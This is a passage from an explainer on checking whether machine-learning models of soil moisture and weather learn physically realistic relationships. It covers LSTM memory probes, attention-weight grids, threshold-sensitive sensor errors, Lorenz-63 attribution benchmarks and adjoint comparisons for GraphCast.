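Here $K$ is how easily the soil conducts water, $\psi$ measures how strongly the soil holds it, and $z$ is height. *A systematic evaluation of the Richards equation for predicting soil moisture* (2026) tested the equation at three sites in Ireland, two of them waterlogged for most of the year. The equation reproduced the seasonal trends well but systematically overestimated moisture when the ground was waterlogged. A network trained on probe readings from such a field might therefore be right about waterlogged soil and still appear to fail a check against the equation.

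Machine learning may also lead to new soil physics. Imperial College London's *AI tackles 50-year-old challenge in soil science* describes a team that used AI to find a new account of how soil retains water, which departs from the assumptions in current hydrological and climate models. The team worked with European soil samples and plans to test the result on other soil databases and in the field. An unexpected relationship should pass such tests on soils that weren't used to derive it before it is treated as a finding.

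### Looking for soil moisture inside an LSTM

Response tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. With an LSTM, researchers can also check whether the network's internal memory contains quantities that hydrologists recognize. *NeuralHydrology* did this with single memory cells for two river basins. But an LSTM doesn't have to store snow or soil moisture in one cell and may spread the information over many.

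In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) therefore examined all the cells together. They trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from a year of daily rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, and from 21 fixed properties of each catchment. The network never received soil moisture or snow depth as an input or a target.

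They then fitted a probe, which in this context is a simple model that tries to read a known quantity from a network's memory. If $c_{i,t}$ is the list of memory values for catchment $i$ on day $t$, the probe estimates soil moisture as

$$\hat s_{i,t} = b + \beta \cdot c_{i,t}$$

The weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$ were the same for every catchment. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of the four soil layers in ERA5-Land, and another for snow depth.

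| Quantity | Median correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 72% |
| Soil moisture, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 81% |
| Soil moisture, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 79% |
| Soil moisture, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 59% |
| Snow depth, 33 snowy catchments | 0.84 | 71% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The paper states that the probe describes 84% of the variation in snow, but 0.84 is the correlation itself.

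The probes tracked changes over time better than absolute levels. In unusually wet or dry catchments, they followed the rises and falls but centred them on the British average. Adding a separate constant for each catchment corrected this offset.

A probe with enough memory values to choose from can find a correlation by chance, so Lees and colleagues ran two controls, one with mismatched catchments and one with the soil moisture shifted in time. The correlations fell in both. British soils are generally wetter in winter, so mismatched catchments still share the seasons, and the drop in that control shows that the memory holds more than the time of year. A stricter control would be to probe an LSTM with random weights, which also mixes a year of rain and temperature and might yield some correlation without having learned anything.

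The targets came from ERA5-Land, so the study compares one model's internal stores with another's. Using satellite-based targets from ESA CCI gave similar results with lower correlations. A probe also needs a target, so it can find only concepts researchers already have. Lees and colleagues suggest that the remaining memory values may hold other information, such as the effects of reservoirs.

They conclude that the LSTM had learned a physically realistic route from weather to river flow. There is good evidence that its memory contains soil-moisture information, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it. A researcher could test this by shifting the memory along the probe's soil-moisture direction just before a storm. If the network uses this direction to represent wetness, it should predict a larger flood.

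According to Higgs and colleagues, Fear and colleagues (2025) later did a similar experiment on a different kind of network, a transformer trained on simulations of physical equations. Fear's team found directions in its internal values that corresponded to concepts such as vortices. Adding a direction during a run induced the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting the direction suppressed it. The same directions worked across different physical systems. Changing the behaviour in this way is stronger evidence than a correlation, although nobody knows whether the technique will work on large operational models.

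### A network designed to show its workings

Wang and colleagues took a different approach and built a network whose parts correspond to soil processes. It predicts tomorrow's moisture at five depths, from 5 centimetres to one metre, using today's moisture at all five and two days of weather. At its centre is a weighted average:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,g(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the moisture at depth $j$ (or the weather, when $j = 0$), $g$ is a learned transformation, and the weights for each depth $i$ add up to 1. The explanation is a grid of these weights, in which a bright square at row $i$ and column $j$ means today's moisture at depth $j$ strongly influences tomorrow's at depth $i$.

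The researchers tried two ways of calculating the weights. One was self-attention, the standard mechanism in transformers, which imposes no soil physics. The other, "knowledge-guided" version uses separate formulas for the weather and for the soil above, below and at the same depth. The separate formulas reflect how water moves through soil, where gravity pulls it down and capillary forces draw it up.

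The grids were first tested on simulated soils with known properties. In slow-draining loam, each depth depended mostly on its neighbours. In fast-draining sand, the deeper layers responded directly to the weather. With loam on top of sand, all the lower depths depended on the moisture at 5 centimetres, because water leaving the loam ran quickly through the sand. With sand on top of loam, each lower depth depended on the one just above it.

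These patterns make physical sense, and the contrast between soils is more persuasive than any single grid. The knowledge-guided formulas depend on the distance between depths, so they tend to produce smooth, orderly grids whatever the data. But the design was identical for loam and sand, so the difference between their grids had to come from the data. The test was still easy. In the layered simulations, the "sand" had the same water-holding properties as the loam and differed only in how fast it conducted water.

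The self-attention version was about as accurate as the other version in the simulations, but its grids were "relatively chaotic". The two versions therefore resemble members of a Rashomon set, a group of models that are about equally accurate but work differently, and only one had a readable explanation. Building physics into a network can narrow the choice among equally accurate models, but methods applied after training cannot.

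For real soils, Wang and colleagues trained the network separately at 20 stations and showed the grids for three. At sandy Falkenberg in Germany, moisture depended mainly on the weather and the layers above. At Cape Charles in the United States, it depended on the weather and on moisture at the same depth the day before. At Upper Bethlehem in the US Virgin Islands, which has the most clay of the three, it depended mostly on moisture at the same depth the day before. Across the three sites, dependence on the previous day's moisture increased with the soil's ability to hold water.

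Three stations would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, and these three also differ in climate. Comparing the weights with clay content at all 20 stations would be a much better test. Wang and colleagues call the interpretation qualitative.

The grid also leaves out part of the calculation. A shortcut in the network carries each depth's own moisture past the weighted average, and more layers then process the result, so a depth with a low weight on itself could still depend heavily on its own past. Raising the moisture at one depth and recording the change at the others would show its full effect on them.

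The added physics had mixed effects on accuracy. At the real stations, the knowledge-guided network had lower average errors than two LSTMs at 5, 10 and 50 centimetres, but higher errors at 20 centimetres and one metre. The researchers suggest that it did badly at one metre because it doesn't account for groundwater. In simulated soil with ten measured depths instead of five, self-attention was more accurate than the knowledge-guided network at most depths. At 20 centimetres, its 15-day error was 0.6 percentage points of moisture, compared with 1.4. So a built-in assumption can improve accuracy when measurements are few and reduce it when there are more.

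### Small errors at critical moments

Wang and colleagues also added random errors of five sizes to their simulated data, and the knowledge-guided network handled large errors best. A test like this measures how much error a model can tolerate on average, but not whether errors do more harm at some moments than at others.

In "Noise Magnitude Alone Does Not Explain Model Failure", a 2026 paper in *Geophysical Research Letters*, Abhilash Singh, Vidhi Singh and Kumar Gaurav study the problem of inferring soil moisture at depths of 10 to 40 centimetres from a sensor at 5 centimetres (*AI Models Falter When Soil Moisture Changes Matter Most*, Critical Zone News, 2026). They argue that the size of a sensor error matters, but that "where the noise enters the physical trajectory is equally important."

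A threshold shows why this is likely. Suppose water starts to drain to 40 centimetres only when the surface moisture exceeds 0.28 m³/m³. If the sensor reads 0.01 too high when the true value is 0.20, a model that has learned the threshold will still correctly predict no drainage. If the true value is 0.275, the same error pushes the reading to 0.285, and the model predicts a pulse of water that never arrives. For small errors in general,

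$$\text{error in prediction} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \times \text{error in input}$$

so a sensor error does most harm where the model's response is steepest.

Because these moments are rare, they have little effect on an importance score averaged over the year. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* deals with a similar problem by defining a "decision-relevant regime", the hours when the soil is drying and its moisture is within 0.02 m³/m³ of the level that triggers irrigation. The paper's reason is that any rule can handle soil that is steadily wet or dry. Researchers could usefully run response tests and calculate attributions separately for the decision-relevant hours.

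A steep response near a threshold also complicates the usual robustness test, which penalizes an explanation for changing when the input changes slightly. Higgs and colleagues point out that a large change may be physically correct near a tipping point or critical threshold. A method that gives the same smooth explanation on both sides of the drainage threshold would score well but miss the change in the soil's behavior there, which is the most important thing to explain.

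### Computing the right answer from equations

All these checks compare a model with general expectations. If researchers know the exact equations of a system, they can compute what the explanation should be. The synthetic benchmarks for attribution maps did this with an invented target that simply added up the effects of separate cells. Higgs and colleagues used Lorenz-63, in which three variables influence each other:

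$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Their network, with its $R^2$ of 0.9999, predicted the three variables 0.25 time units ahead. To get the correct sensitivities, they used the tangent-linear model, which tracks how a small change in the starting state grows or shrinks:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-10 & 10 & 0\\ 28-z & -1 & -x\\ y & x & -\tfrac{8}{3}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}$$

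Applying this equation through the forecast gives a table of nine slopes, one for each of the three outputs with respect to each of the three inputs. The calculation doesn't use the network.

The researchers made three references because explanation methods measure different things. The reference for the network's gradient is the slopes themselves. For Input×Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, they multiplied each slope by the value of its input. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, they averaged each slope along a path from the mean state and multiplied the average by the change in its input along that path.

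| Agreement at 500 sampled states | Matching reference | Another reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signs that agree | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The range of 0.86 to 0.99 leaves out the α1β0 rule, which discards negative signals and did worse than the other methods. The figures in the last column are low because a correct SHAP attribution looks nothing like a correct sensitivity. A researcher who compared a SHAP chart with a physical model's sensitivities could therefore wrongly reject a good network. Signs agree fairly well even when attributions are compared with the wrong reference, so checking signs is as weak a test here as it is for rain and soil.

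The path of Lorenz-63 traces two wings, like a butterfly's. Small changes in the starting state hardly matter within a wing, but in the corridor between the wings they can determine which wing comes next. Surprisingly, the network's explanations agreed better with the physics in the corridor, even though its forecasts were better within the wings.

Training penalizes forecast errors, so it does little to correct a slope that barely affects them. For example, suppose the true slope within a wing is 0.10 and the network has learned 0.05. If the input is 0.2 away from a state that the network predicts perfectly, the forecast error is only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the true slope in the corridor is 5 and the network has learned 4.8, the error at the same distance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This error is four times as large, although the slope is wrong by 4% instead of 50%.

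Part of the pattern may come from how Higgs and colleagues scored agreement. They measured whether the explanation and the reference pointed in the same direction, regardless of size. In the corridor, one direction dominates the reference, so a network scores well if it gets that direction right, while in the wings it has to get several right. Forecast error was also fairly weakly correlated with the dominance of one direction, with a rank correlation of 0.23. The main conclusion still holds despite both points, because the network had wrong sensitivities in places where its forecasts were excellent.

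A soil moisture model could easily forecast well through a long dry season despite a badly wrong response to rain, because the soil changes so little. Nobody would notice the error until the first storm. Response tests on dry-season records would reveal it earlier.

### Adjoint models and AI weather forecasts

Physical models of the atmosphere and soil are approximate, but researchers can compute how sensitive their outputs are to each input. Testing inputs one at a time would take a separate run for each, and a weather model's starting state contains millions of values. An adjoint model instead works backwards from one feature of the forecast, such as the wind energy over a city, and calculates that feature's sensitivity to every starting value in a single pass.

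A model of a single soil layer shows the procedure. Suppose the soil keeps 97% of its moisture each day, and rain soaks into a layer 300 mm deep:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.97\,\theta_t + \frac{P_t}{300}$$

The sensitivity of the final moisture to earlier moisture starts at 1 on the last day and is multiplied by 0.97 for each day back in time. One millimetre of rain on the last day raises the final moisture by 1/300, or 0.0033 m³/m³. One millimetre 30 days earlier raises it by 0.97³⁰/300, or 0.0013 m³/m³. Training software calculates a neural network's gradients in the same way, so researchers can compare them directly with these sensitivities. If an LSTM had learned this soil correctly, its gradients for past rain would fade at the same rate.

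Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons for AI weather models, with opposite results. In one, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) examined what the wind energy of the storm Xynthia over the Bay of Biscay depended on. They compared the gradients of an AI model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical weather model. In both models, the storm's growth depended mainly on the same narrow filament of moist air. The patterns for temperature and wind were also similar, though the AI model's patterns were smoother. This is good evidence that the AI model had learned realistic relationships for this storm, because a model relying on coincidences would probably have been sensitive to unrelated, distant places.

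Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the sensitivities of two weather models with those of the physical model MPAS-A. The two were GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with learned components. GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large. A forecast for one place should depend on conditions upstream, where the air is coming from, but GraphCast lacked this upstream structure and had spurious sensitivity at the location of the disturbance itself. NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to the next.

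The gradients were numerically exact in both models, so the fault was in what the models had learned, not in the explanation method. A gradient map of GraphCast would accurately show how the model's output responds to its inputs, even though that response is physically wrong.

The two studies used different physical references and looked at different features of the forecast, so they don't show that one AI model is better than the other. Xynthia is also a single case. Repeating both tests on both AI models would separate the effect of the model from that of the weather.

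Wrong sensitivities matter most when researchers use them. Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting conditions from the ERA5 reanalysis, which cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast errors by 86%. These adjustments may partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults, because the method looks for whatever starting state makes GraphCast's forecast accurate. Higgs and colleagues treat the adjustments as a way to expose errors in ERA5, but they are evidence about ERA5 only to the extent that they also improve a different model's forecasts.

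For soil moisture, sensitivities matter in products such as SMAP Level 4, which use satellite readings to correct a land model. The correction factor $K$ depends on the slope $H$ of the observation operator, the step that turns soil moisture into an expected satellite signal:

$$K = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 H}{H^2\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the expected error in the model's soil moisture and $\sigma_o$ is the error in the satellite signal. Suppose these are 0.04 m³/m³ and 4 kelvin, and the true slope is −150 kelvin per unit of soil moisture. A signal 4 kelvin colder than predicted then indicates wetter soil, and the soil moisture estimate rises by 0.018 m³/m³. If a neural network that has learned a slope of +50 replaces the operator, the same signal incorrectly lowers the estimate by 0.016 m³/m³.

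This may explain why Shan, Steele‐Dunne and colleagues had earlier found that a neural-network operator did not guarantee better estimates of surface soil moisture. Their follow-up paper, *On the Importance of the Jacobian of a DNN Observation Operator* (2026), uses a synthetic experiment to test whether such networks reproduce the physical sensitivities. Tian and colleagues asked the same question about GraphCast, but errors in an observation operator's sensitivities directly affect data that other researchers use.

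Physical references have errors too. An adjoint describes only the effects of small changes, so it can mislead near a threshold such as the critical moisture, where the slope changes abruptly. It also has all the faults of the physical model it is derived from. Where an AI model and an adjoint disagree, the adjoint is more likely to be right if the process is well understood, as the movement of air is. This would be a poor assumption for waterlogged soil in Ireland, which is less well understood.

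Most soil studies don't need an adjoint, because running a land model at a single site takes little compute. A researcher can add a millimetre of rain to each of the past 365 days in turn, record the change in today's moisture, and compare the results with an LSTM's gradients for the same days. The two models must represent the same layer of soil. *Diagnosing the representation of surface and layered soil moisture* (Massoud, Collier and colleagues, 2026) found that assuming the surface and layered soil-moisture variables in Earth system models are equivalent can introduce significant biases. A difference in depth alone could make a sound network look wrong, because deeper soil responds to rain later and the effect lasts longer.
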